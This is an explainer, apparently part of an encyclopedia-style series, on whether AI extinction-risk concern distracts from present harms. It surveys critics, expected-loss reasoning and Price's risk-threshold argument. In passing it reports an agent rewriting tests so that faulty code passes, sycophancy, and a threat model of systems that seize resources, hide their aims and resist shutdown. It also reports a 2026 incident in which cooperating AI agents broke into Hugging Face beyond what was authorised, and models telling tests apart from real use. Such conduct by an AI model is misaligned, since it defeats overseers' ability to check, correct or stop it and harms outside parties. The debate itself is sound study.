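# Does concern about AI extinction risk distract from present alignment problems? The debate and the oil-refining analogy

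## What the dispute is about

Researchers disagree about whether concern over human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) distracts from the failures of current AI systems. Critics say this concern draws effort away from those failures. Others answer that extinction risk needs its own research, and a third group argues that fixing present failures is the best preparation for it. People in the third group sometimes compare AI to oil refining. They suggest that if the early oil industry had built strong safety habits around its refineries, those habits might have grown with the industry and reduced the environmental damage that followed.

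Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a struggle between two research fields over attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding. AI ethics studies bias, fairness and accountability in the systems that companies and governments deploy. AI safety studies how to keep capable systems reliable and under control, and the worry about extinction developed in this field. The picture of two opposed camps still shapes how people argue, but Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, warn that it is a caricature, since many people hold views from both camps and many more fit neither.

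### The main terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as an inescapable dystopia. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe that the public argument about AI is mostly about extinction. They describe two ways AI could lead to it. Someone could use an AI model to design and release a pathogen deadlier than any natural one, or an AI system could pursue goals that conflict with human survival and be too capable for anyone to stop. The dispute over alignment concerns the second.

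Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) to make a faulty program pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests. People who fear extinction expect the same problem in far more capable systems. In Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument, developers fail to specify exactly what they want. Whatever its final goal, the system finds it useful to keep running, gather resources and keep that goal unchanged. It improves its own abilities until they exceed those of its makers, and when the makers notice the mistake and try to switch it off, it successfully resists. Products on sale today already show the failure to specify, but people disagree about whether the rest follows.

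Present alignment problems are cases of misalignment in systems already in use. For example, a chatbot whose training rewarded answers that people liked may tell a user that a poor business plan is excellent. Researchers call this sycophancy, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count it among the standard topics of AI safety.

Present harms are a wider class that covers all the damage AI does now, whether or not misalignment causes it. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific review, mentions falling demand for entry-level staff in creative professions. An image generator that takes work from a junior illustrator may be doing exactly what its developer and its buyer want. Bias is harder to classify. A hiring model that gives women lower scores can be described as misaligned, but Bristow and colleagues think the word is too mild for a decision that damages someone's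 job prospects or credit score.

A long-tail risk is an outcome that someone considers unlikely but so harmful that it may account for most of the expected loss. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If AI had a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would be eight million lives, which is more than in a disaster certain to kill five million.

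### Two disputes under one name

The complaint about distraction belongs to two disputes that people often confuse. In public debate, extinction risk competes for attention with every present harm. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, for instance, wanted attention on misinformation, biased training data and the erosion of privacy. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) lists concerns that sceptics rank above superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), including self-driving car accidents, surveillance and unemployment. Some of the sceptics it cites put climate change or war ahead of any problem with AI.

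Technical researchers have a narrower dispute about extinction risk and present alignment problems. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in an online post that alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. He feared that companies would use alignment methods to make extremely cautious, inoffensive systems, and that frustrated users would turn against alignment. Stephen Casper, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed with that concern but rejected the general idea that work on existential safety is separate from near-term work. Both men took extinction risk seriously, but they differed over how far the same technical work could address both it and present problems.

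An argument can succeed in one of these disputes and fail in the other. Suppose researchers learn something about controlling stronger systems by training a chatbot not to flatter. That is a good reason for alignment researchers to study flattery, but it doesn't help the illustrator, who didn't lose her work because of an alignment failure. Or suppose a parliament spent a whole session on rogue AI and never reached a bill on automated hiring. The critics would have a sound complaint about public priorities, but it wouldn't help a laboratory decide how to divide its staff between studying flattery and studying deception.

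Some tasks also address only one kind of risk. Swoboda and colleagues mention removing bias and toxic language from training data, which makes sense on certain views of current risk but looks ineffective on certain views of existential risk.

### What attention to extinction might displace

Displacement occurs when one problem loses a resource because another receives it. The resource may be public attention, money, researchers or legislative time. These are scarce in different ways, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

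For each alleged effect of extinction talk, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the pattern exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it leaves less for present problems. Investment in generative AI, for example, nearly octupled from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both trends more simply, and they add that a growing total could pay for work on both extinction risk and present problems. Investors' money is in any case a poor test, because few researchers on algorithmic bias compete for venture capital. A trade-off would be much easier to see in the fixed annual budget of a foundation or research council.

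The total amount of public attention to AI can grow. Space on a newspaper's front page is limited, but a story about extinction may bring in readers who go on to read about bias. Counts of articles and searches can show whether interest in present harms fell as interest in extinction rose, but not who received grants.

Whether concern about extinction risk draws researchers away from present problems depends on what they would otherwise have studied, which is hard to know. A doctoral student who writes a thesis on rogue AI can't write another on fairness at the same time, so in a sense fairness research has one fewer person. But Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and the alignment community to problems in control theory and to people who want to reduce existential risk. Many people with that motive might never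 have gone into fairness research. Career histories and surveys of students would provide evidence on this, but a count of papers would not.

Legislative time is the resource closest to being fixed, because a legislature sits for a limited number of days. The relevant evidence is what happened to bills on present harms in the sessions that also considered catastrophic risk.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy deny that extinction risk and present problems compete for limited resources. They argue that work on safe machines would help to resolve many of the problems that critics say it distracts from. This argument has some force for technical research, where one method may serve both purposes, but much less for parliaments, which have limited time.

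### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Writers on AI often call present harms "near-term" issues and extinction a "long-term" one. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that these labels mix four separate questions: how advanced the AI systems are, how soon their effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. For example, in a 2017 career guide, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced.

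The four matters do not always go together in real cases. Software that courts or lenders use today could entrench an inequality for generations, which would be a long-term effect of current technology. Someone who expects dangerous systems within five years has a "long-term" worry about the near future. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that dividing concerns into near-term and long-term had also led researchers to neglect what falls in between, such as the state of an industry after five or ten more years of present trends.

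Prioritising the most certain problems conflicts with prioritising the most extreme ones, and Prunkl and Whittlestone thought this conflict might be a central cause of the divide. The sceptical Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* puts certainty first, arguing that the unknowns multiply as forecasts reach further ahead, which makes planning around them impractical. People who put extremity first accept that working on the worst outcomes involves speculative research. This disagreement has little to do with when superhuman AI will arrive, and arguing about dates can obscure it. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the extinction threat with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose warnings about the threat are the best known, had never assumed it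 was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem already.

Bristow and colleagues also object that the label "near-term" can make people who care about discrimination sound short-sighted, while "long-term" flatters those who apply it to themselves. They add that both labels may be wrong about timing, because discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future and failures of control may do significant harm within a decade.

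The term "long-tail" is no safer, because many people who worry about extinction do not think it improbable. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, give the critics' case in terms of "low-probability, high-impact" risks. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety, argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite a comparative optimist, the safety researcher Rohin Shah, who in 2019 put the chance of things going well by default at 90 percent. Not every outcome in the remaining tenth is extinction, but few engineers would call a one-in-ten chance of failure remote. An objection to chasing tiny probabilities of enormous losses therefore applies to someone who puts the risk at one in a million, but not to someone who thinks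 it likely.

### How the quarrel developed

The two research communities developed separately. In Roytburg and Miller's account, AI safety began with the philosophical arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later gave it a technical programme. The paper named five problems, including reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. AI ethics drew on critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics, and focused on deployed systems and the people they disadvantage. The charge of distraction dates from the same years. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, made it in the *New York Times* in 2016, and by 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum was writing about rival factions of "presentists" and "futurists".

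The dispute reached the general public in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. According to Bristow and colleagues, other researchers who work on the risks of AI attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers and disregarding harm the industry was already doing. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, then issued a statement on extinction risk, which technology executives signed alongside academics and politicians. An editorial in *Nature* in June replied that the doomsday story encouraged a race between nations and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the industry, dismissed the story as a diversion by people who were investing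 heavily in AI companies.

In the research literature, the two sides mostly ignored each other. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. But 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had published work that matched keywords from both fields. In a different set of 3,555 papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4 percent as disengaged from the other field and only 32 papers as outright attacks on it. A language model did the first sorting and the two researchers checked the unusual cases and a sample of the rest, so the small categories are approximate.

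Of the few papers that engaged closely with the other field, whether to build on it or to criticise it, roughly a third dealt with moral reasoning and a similar share with reward modelling, which means teaching a system what people prefer. None dealt with robustness against deliberate attack, the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers. The two fields therefore engage with each other mainly over whose values a system should follow, and hardly at all over much of the engineering.

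By 2026 the distinction between present failures and the larger danger had begun to weaken. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that year's International AI Safety Report classes fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice as malfunctions, along with a still hypothetical loss of control over AI systems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise covers system evaluations, downstream impacts and loss of control in a single chapter on risk assessment. Events also weakened the distinction, since by that summer AI agents had gone beyond what anyone had authorised, with serious effects on outside organisations.

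## The view that extinction risk draws effort away from present problems

The best-known critics of the extinction debate kept their position after the incidents of summer 2026. Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), still regards the debate as a diversion. She told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that technology executives market faulty, unreliable systems as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing law.

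Gebru had made her case in March 2023, three days after the Future of Life Institute published its letter. She wrote a reply with the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, her co-authors on a well-known 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the spread of synthetic media (DAIR, 2023). They called it dangerous to be distracted by an imagined AI utopia or apocalypse, and they wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' output.

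These critics also care about whose suffering counts. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Margaret Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, argued that if society waits for a threat that reaches even the most privileged person in the world, it implies that the threats marginalised people face today don't matter yet (quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*).

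Other critics take extinction more seriously. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, accepted that recent advances may have made a rogue AI more likely, but argued that other risks were as important and much more urgent. They assumed that most people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction thought runaway AI was some way off and would need an unforeseeable scientific advance. On that assumption, harms that governments could reduce immediately should come first. The assumption is now harder to defend. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 percent, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. The argument that other risks are more urgent won't persuade anyone who agrees with him.

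Gebru and Bender still warn against hype about superintelligence in t3n's *Superintelligenz oder Hype?* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, wishes he had spoken up sooner. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that constant attention to end-of-the-world scenarios had made matters worse. Some public figures have moved the other way. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* describes Senator Bernie Sanders as a new convert to the fear of extinction. Bill Gates has also become more worried, but his warning in Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) is about mass unemployment and political upheaval, which are much closer to what the critics want people to discuss.

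### The argument in steps

Few of the critics set out their argument formally, but it has roughly this form:

1. The attention, money, researchers and legislative time available for AI problems are limited. (Empirical)
2. Public warnings about extinction move some of these resources away from present harms. (Empirical)
3. The work that loses out would have prevented serious harm, while the work that gains does little to make extinction less likely. (Empirical)
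4. People who are suffering harm now should not have to wait while others guard against a larger harm that may never come. (Moral)
5. Therefore governments, funders and researchers should not make extinction from AI a leading priority. (Moral conclusion)

Surveys and spending records can test whether warnings move resources, but no survey can settle the fourth premise. Critics say the warnings move effort through competition for attention, the pull of prestige and the interests of AI companies. They also doubt that the favoured work achieves much, because nobody can check the forecasts behind it.

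### Competition for attention

Blake Richards and his three co-authors argue in the Noema essay that public attention tends to gather on a single topic, because legislators and academics have limited time and people take cues from one another about what deserves notice. Extinction, they say, is so severe in theory that it can attract more attention than its probability warrants. Regulators and researchers then follow the public discussion and have less time to address surveillance or biased decisions.

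Rules meant to reduce extinction risk may also hinder work on present problems. A government that fears an uncontrollable AI might restrict the open release of models and training data. Richards and his co-authors think such restrictions could hamper efforts to make AI systems transparent and to prevent monopolies. A researcher who has to fill in a questionnaire about existential risk may give less thought to whether her results are reproducible or her model is biased.

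Richards and his co-authors also claim that putting extinction first may impair work on known risks, but that putting known risks first does not impair work on extinction. Limited attention alone can't explain this asymmetry, because an hour spent on bias is also an hour not spent on rogue AI. The asymmetry holds only if work on present problems also reduces the risk of extinction, which they believe it does. They expect the path to extinction to pass through visible stages, such as the full automation of mining, shipping and chip-making, where people could still step in.

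Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar argument in a public debate in June 2023. According to an unsympathetic account on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, she said talk of extinction was dangerous because it took energy away from real problems. She also thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would build an uncontrollable AI in the foreseeable future. In a 2024 interview with *El País*, she called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative".

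The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has herself written on existential risk, makes a milder version of the complaint. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who are already repairing today's brittle systems, may persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and makes practical lawmakers wary of anything that sounds like science fiction. She acknowledges the objection that fear of extinction focuses attention and funding, but replies that this focus becomes counterproductive when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust.

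Kasirzadeh's complaint is, however, stronger against newspapers, hearings and executives' speeches than against research journals. She and Bálint Gyevnár reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. If extinction takes up so little of the published research, it can't have displaced much of the rest.

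Some people who work on present harms think the two concerns need not compete. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, quoted the position of an AI policy working group she belongs to in VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. The group held that neglected present harms and uncertain future hazards both needed urgent attention and could be addressed together.

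### Money and students follow prestige

Another mechanism works through careers. Wealthy donors decide that extinction is the most important problem and pay for institutes, fellowships and jobs. Career advisers then recommend the field, and ambitious students enter it. They become the experts whom journalists and officials consult, which raises the field's standing and attracts more donors.

There is some evidence for each step. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) blames a technology elite with enormous power to shape the conversation, and gives the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire, who had "sudden wealth in search of a cause". Jessica Dai, in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, notes that 80,000 Hours, an influential careers organisation, ranked technical alignment work as the most valuable path it recommended. Marcus, quoted in Science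 and Culture, guesses that people who warn of doom have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more.

Marcus's figure is a loose estimate, and even an exact total would not show that fairness research had lost anything, because a donor who cares only about extinction might otherwise have given the money to pandemic research or kept it. The claim that concern about extinction draws effort away from present problems is more convincing for students who have not yet chosen a subject, and for universities and public funders that follow trends.

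### What companies gain

The most prominent accusation is that AI companies profit from frightening people about their own products. It has several parts, and some could be true even if others are false.

A company that warns of its product's enormous power also advertises that power. The June 2023 *Nature* editorial, excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the race between nations helps technology firms because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus makes a similar charge about warnings from outside the companies. He writes that people who said human-level AI was near wanted to slow its development, but they gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to the nation.

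If lawmakers worry mainly about AI systems that don't exist yet, a company can put off its present duties by promising to be careful with those systems while changing little about the ones it sells. Alex Hanna and Bender make this complaint in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They call the promises that AI executives made to President Biden in 2023 toothless, and say they hinted at theoretical apocalypse instead of dealing with real risks. In her October 2026 interview, two days after executives signed another set of voluntary standards at the White House, Gebru called what was happening regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

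The executives who give the warnings may then help write those rules. Lazar and his co-authors thought the regulations AI leaders had proposed would cement the leaders' power. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who used to work at Google, raised the same worry about the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, she says a few large companies want to set the pace and expect everyone else to accept it.

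Finally, talk of rogue machines can shift the blame for harm. If people describe an AI system as an agent with plans of its own, they may forget to ask who built it, tested it badly and released it. Gebru and her co-authors argued in 2023 that the builders are accountable. The Contrarian borrows Dan Davies's term "accountability sink", a place where responsibility disappears, and accuses OpenAI of using a break-in by its agents at the AI company Hugging Face to hint that the frightening future had already arrived.

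Many people who warn of extinction have no stake in an AI company. Goudarzi (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories of the extinction statement, but also Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor who had recently left Google to speak more freely. Brauner and Chan report in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that more than 100 AI professors signed it too. And a motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false, just as fire is a real danger even though smoke alarm companies profit from the fear of it.

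The warnings may not be good for business. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that if they were marketing, they failed badly, because the alarm of September 2026 led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as the leading laboratories needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. There are also commercial interests on both sides of the debate. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and expressed doubts about futuristic predictions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google.

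These replies refute the claim that extinction risk is merely a sales pitch. They don't refute most of the critics' case, which concerns the effects of the warnings and doesn't require anyone to be lying. Richards and his co-authors think most people giving the warnings are sincere but haven't considered the consequences. A sincere executive can still propose a rule that happens to suit her company, so it makes sense to examine the rule closely. That doesn't require deciding whether she believes what she says about extinction.

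### Forecasts without feedback

The critics also doubt that work on preventing extinction can succeed. An engineer who repairs a biased lending model can measure its errors before and after the change to see whether the repair worked. Researchers can't test a safeguard against human extinction this way, because there are no past cases to learn from and nobody would survive to learn from the first. They and their funders can therefore spend years on a useless safeguard without discovering that it is useless.

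This is why Lazar and his co-authors want to concentrate on what people can study, understand and control, including existing AI systems and their immediate successors. By the same logic, Kasirzadeh wants a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation, and laws aimed at specific failures that an inspector can observe. Legislators could then act without first agreeing on how likely a superintelligence is to kill everyone.

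Big Technology objects that putting a figure such as 10 percent on extinction risk makes a guess look like a calculation. Hooker thinks the record of earlier warnings should make people cautious about new ones. She recalls that Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, considered the company's GPT-2 model too dangerous to release. GPT-2 now seems quaint compared with the many stronger models released since.

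Hooker's example also shows that some of these forecasts do get feedback. A warning about a particular model can turn out to be wrong within a few years, and the person who gave it should then lose some credibility. Only the prediction of extinction itself can't be checked in time, and reassuring predictions have the same problem. When Richards and his co-authors call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, they are forecasting the same unfamiliar future, also without past cases. The lack of feedback is a good reason to distrust confident estimates, whether high or low, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

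### When displacement is a fault

Suppose a foundation moves a million dollars from auditing hiring software to testing whether AI agents can escape their controls. With less money for audits, some job applicants may suffer. But the move is a mistake only if the audits would have done more good than the tests.

Richards and his co-authors, who are among the critics, themselves accept that some problems should draw effort away from others. They point out that humanity spends little on deflecting asteroids, even though a large one could wipe out our species, and concentrates on problems such as the switch to clean energy. They approve of this because a strike is improbable and climate change is pressing. They object to the focus on AI extinction because they think the risk resembles that of an asteroid strike. Whether they are right depends on how likely AI extinction is and how much anyone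 can do about it.

Some proponents of this view anticipate the reply that extinction is so bad that even a tiny chance of it must come first. They compare this reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible punishment for disbelief is infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, gives an infinite expected loss, so the wager would outweigh every ordinary concern. The comparison works against arguments that use infinite losses, but not against people who think extinction is likely.

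The critics also question whether people who warn of extinction believe it. If they did, Lazar and his co-authors wrote, the industry leaders among them would shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. By September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had taken a small step in that direction by calling for slower development, with support from Altman and Elon Musk. Hooker still wonders why such leaders don't act on their fears in their daily work, given that they control the technology. That is a fair question for executives, but it doesn't apply to the academics who signed the same statement, because they don't run data centres.

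Even people who agreed on every probability could disagree about what to do. One might give equal weight to each life saved, now or later, while another might think that someone whose application a faulty program has already rejected has a stronger claim to help than people who face a possible disaster. Whittaker's argument and the opposite view both depend on a judgement of this kind.

### The complaint about alignment research

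The complaint so far has been that work on extinction risk takes resources from present problems. A different complaint, from within alignment research, is that researchers who justify their work by distant catastrophe end up with methods badly suited to the failures people encounter now. Dai argued this in 2023, when alignment mostly meant training chatbots on human preferences.

In this method, developers start with a model trained on a huge body of text. People, or another AI model, compare pairs of its answers and pick the one that is more helpful, honest and harmless. A separate model learns to predict these choices, and the developers use its predictions to adjust the original model. Dai compares this to a focus group. She thinks the method is almost perfectly designed to make a product that customers like, and calls much alignment work "product development in disguise".

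She thinks the method teaches a chatbot to sound good, which is easier than teaching it to be good. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe an Asian female student whose name began with M. One called her Mei Ling and the other Mei Chen, and both described her as shy, studious and diligent, so training had removed the slurs but not the stereotype. Two answers only illustrate her more general point, but chatbots' sycophancy toward users supports it.

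Dai also argues that many harms don't come from a chatbot's answers. A court might use an algorithm that reduces the number of people in jail but leaves racial disparities unchanged. Better preference training wouldn't help, because the problem is what the court asks the algorithm to do and who can challenge the result. Dai doesn't want alignment research to stop, and she accepts that its methods may help with concrete harms. She acknowledges that many people who fear extinction share her criticisms of the companies' approach.

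Her technical criticism applies to the methods of 2023, but similar complaints continue. Kasirzadeh wanted mandatory tests against deliberate attacks and more monitoring of systems after release, which both address failures that a system's pleasant manner can hide. In September 2026 The Contrarian said the industry's "obsession" with alignment was convenient for companies because it shifts attention from the choices they are making to what a machine might decide.

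The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 only partly supports Dai's argument. Big Technology reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to exploit gaps in the site's security while pursuing a goal in a test. As Dai's criticism suggests, teaching a chatbot to give agreeable answers would do little to prevent that. But people worried about extinction had been warning about agents that get out of control and cooperate to reach a goal, so in this case, at least, they were studying a failure that harmed a real company.

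## The view that catastrophic risk needs direct work

Long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, some researchers and donors wanted work aimed directly at preventing an AI catastrophe. They did not expect fixing chatbots and hiring software to be enough, partly because they doubted that methods for present systems would work on much stronger ones. The 2023 statement on extinction risk, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, ranked the problem with pandemics and nuclear war. The main reason for ranking it so high is the size of the possible loss.

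### The expected-loss argument

For example, a foundation might have enough money for only one of two programmes. The first would certainly prevent 1,000 deaths. The second would reduce by one in a million the chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people alive. On average, the second programme would prevent 8,000 deaths (eight billion divided by a million), so a foundation that wanted to save as many lives as possible would choose it.

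If the second programme lowers the chance by only one in ten million, the expected figure falls to 800 and the first programme is better. The two are equally good if the reduction is one in eight million.

Nobody can tell which of these figures is right, because there are no past human extinctions on which to base an estimate. The foundation has to guess, and the ranking depends on its guess.

A donor deciding whether to fund a research programme has to guess both how likely the disaster is and how much of that risk the programme would remove. If the risk is 10 percent and the programme removes one part in 100,000 of it, the chance of disaster falls by one in a million. If the risk is 1 percent, the same programme lowers the chance by one in ten million. Two donors who agree about the quality of the research can therefore rank programmes differently if they disagree about the risk. A donor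 who puts the risk at 10 percent still should not pay for research that she thinks is useless.

Some work might even increase the risk. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 essay in Transformer, notes that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. It also quotes Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, as saying that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something was going wrong.

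### "Big Bang, Low Bar"

People can sometimes decide whether to take a risk seriously without knowing exactly how likely it is. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) proposes that people may ignore a possible disaster only if it is very improbable, and that the worse the disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be.

Price, an emeritus professor of philosophy at Cambridge, borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room admits many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one could kill them. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. In both places, the evidence needed depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Price thinks wrongly dismissing extinction risk would be by far the worse mistake in the AI debate, so people who want to set the risk aside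 need much stronger evidence than people who want to look into it.

Price mainly criticizes the June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which called talk of existential risk fearmongering. He objects that the editors could not have had the expertise to rule out the risk with enough certainty, when scientists as prominent as Stuart Russell took it seriously. He does not claim that the editors were wrong about the risk.

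He compares them to the officials responsible for the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had warned six months earlier that the seals could fail. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours for a delay. Thiokol's managers agreed at first but gave in when NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the risk at about one in 100.

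Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude standard for AI. Airlines have roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and he thinks an acceptable risk of extinction could be no higher than that. This comparison is weaker than the rule, because it isn't clear what counts as one flight in AI development. It could be a training run, a new product or a whole century.

The rule also gives stronger support for investigating the risk than for any particular budget. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders tests, which are cheap and may settle the matter, but she doesn't operate on everyone with chest pain. In the same way, a low bar gives a government good reason to pay researchers to find out whether AI agents resist being switched off. But whether the government should spend ten million dollars or ten billion, and how much it should take from road safety, depends on what the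 money would achieve. Price accepts that limited time and money force people to choose. He recommends that one research community cover both short-term and long-term risks, which he thinks would waste less effort than separate groups of specialists.

### Neglect, lead time and irreversibility

The argument from neglect is that an extra researcher can often achieve more on a problem few people work on, because many of the easier questions are still open. In May 2024, 25 leading AI scientists warned that world leaders were not doing enough about AI risks. One of them, Jan Brauner, told the University of Oxford (2024) that the AI world was concentrating on more capable systems and treating safety and ethics as an afterthought. Since he mentioned both safety and ethics, his complaint supports giving both fields more money, not moving money from one to the other.

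The claim that extinction risk is neglected was stronger ten years ago. Wealthy technology donors have since spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is still little compared with the hundreds of billions that AI developers have announced for data centres (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). So work on extinction risk is neglected compared with building AI, but it may not be compared with research on fairness. Neglect alone is also a poor reason to work on a problem, since hardly anyone works on perpetual-motion machines and an extra researcher there would achieve nothing.

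The lead-time argument is that some preparations take longer than the warning would allow. A government that waits until an AI system is plainly dangerous may have to set up an inspectorate, train its staff and negotiate with other countries while the system is running. Bengio and colleagues add that AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

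They also warn that if governments move too soon, they may lock in measures that don't work. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a rule based on a fixed amount of computing power in training, would already have become unworkable. He thinks the useful policies will keep changing with the technology. If he is right, the argument from lead time favours preparations that stay useful as AI changes, such as training inspectors, over detailed rules for current systems.

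The third argument is that extinction is irreversible. After the loss of *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the seals and flew again. Nobody could redesign anything after human extinction, so safeguards against it would have to work the first time. This argument is weaker if misaligned systems first fail in ways that people can recover from, because engineers can learn from those failures, as they did from the break-in at Hugging Face. But people who stress irreversibility fear that a more capable system would hide its aims until nobody could stop it. In that case, engineers would mostly have learned about less capable systems from the early failures.

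### Objections to the calculation

Pascal's mugging is a version of the critics' comparison with Pascal's wager that doesn't involve infinite losses. An unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Even if the passer-by thinks this is almost certainly a lie, the stranger can raise the promised reward until the expected gain exceeds the money in the wallet. Price calls the objection reasonable but answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

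That reply deals with only one of the two guesses. Someone who puts extinction at 10 percent may still think that a single research programme lowers the risk by only one in a million. But ten thousand such programmes would lower it by one percentage point if their effects simply added together. The comparison with the mugger is fair only if everyone's combined effort has a tiny chance of working.

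Some critics disregard the estimates altogether because they are hard to check. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends dismissing long-range forecasts that deserve little confidence. It adds that the number of worried experts is no substitute for evidence, because experts have the same biases as everyone else. Price replies that people who manage risks often have to use rough, disputed probabilities based on expert judgement, and that doing nothing is also a choice. The *Challenger* engineers also lacked large statistical trials, but they had designed the part that failed, and nobody knows a future superintelligence that well. Price's reply shows that an uncertain risk should not be treated as zero, but it doesn't give the foundation in the example a better estimate.

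One moral objection is that living people have stronger claims than people who may never exist. This matters for longtermists, who consider the long-term future a key moral priority and often count the generations that extinction would prevent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that some philosophers think adding people to the world does not improve it. The worked example avoids this dispute because all eight billion people in it are already alive.

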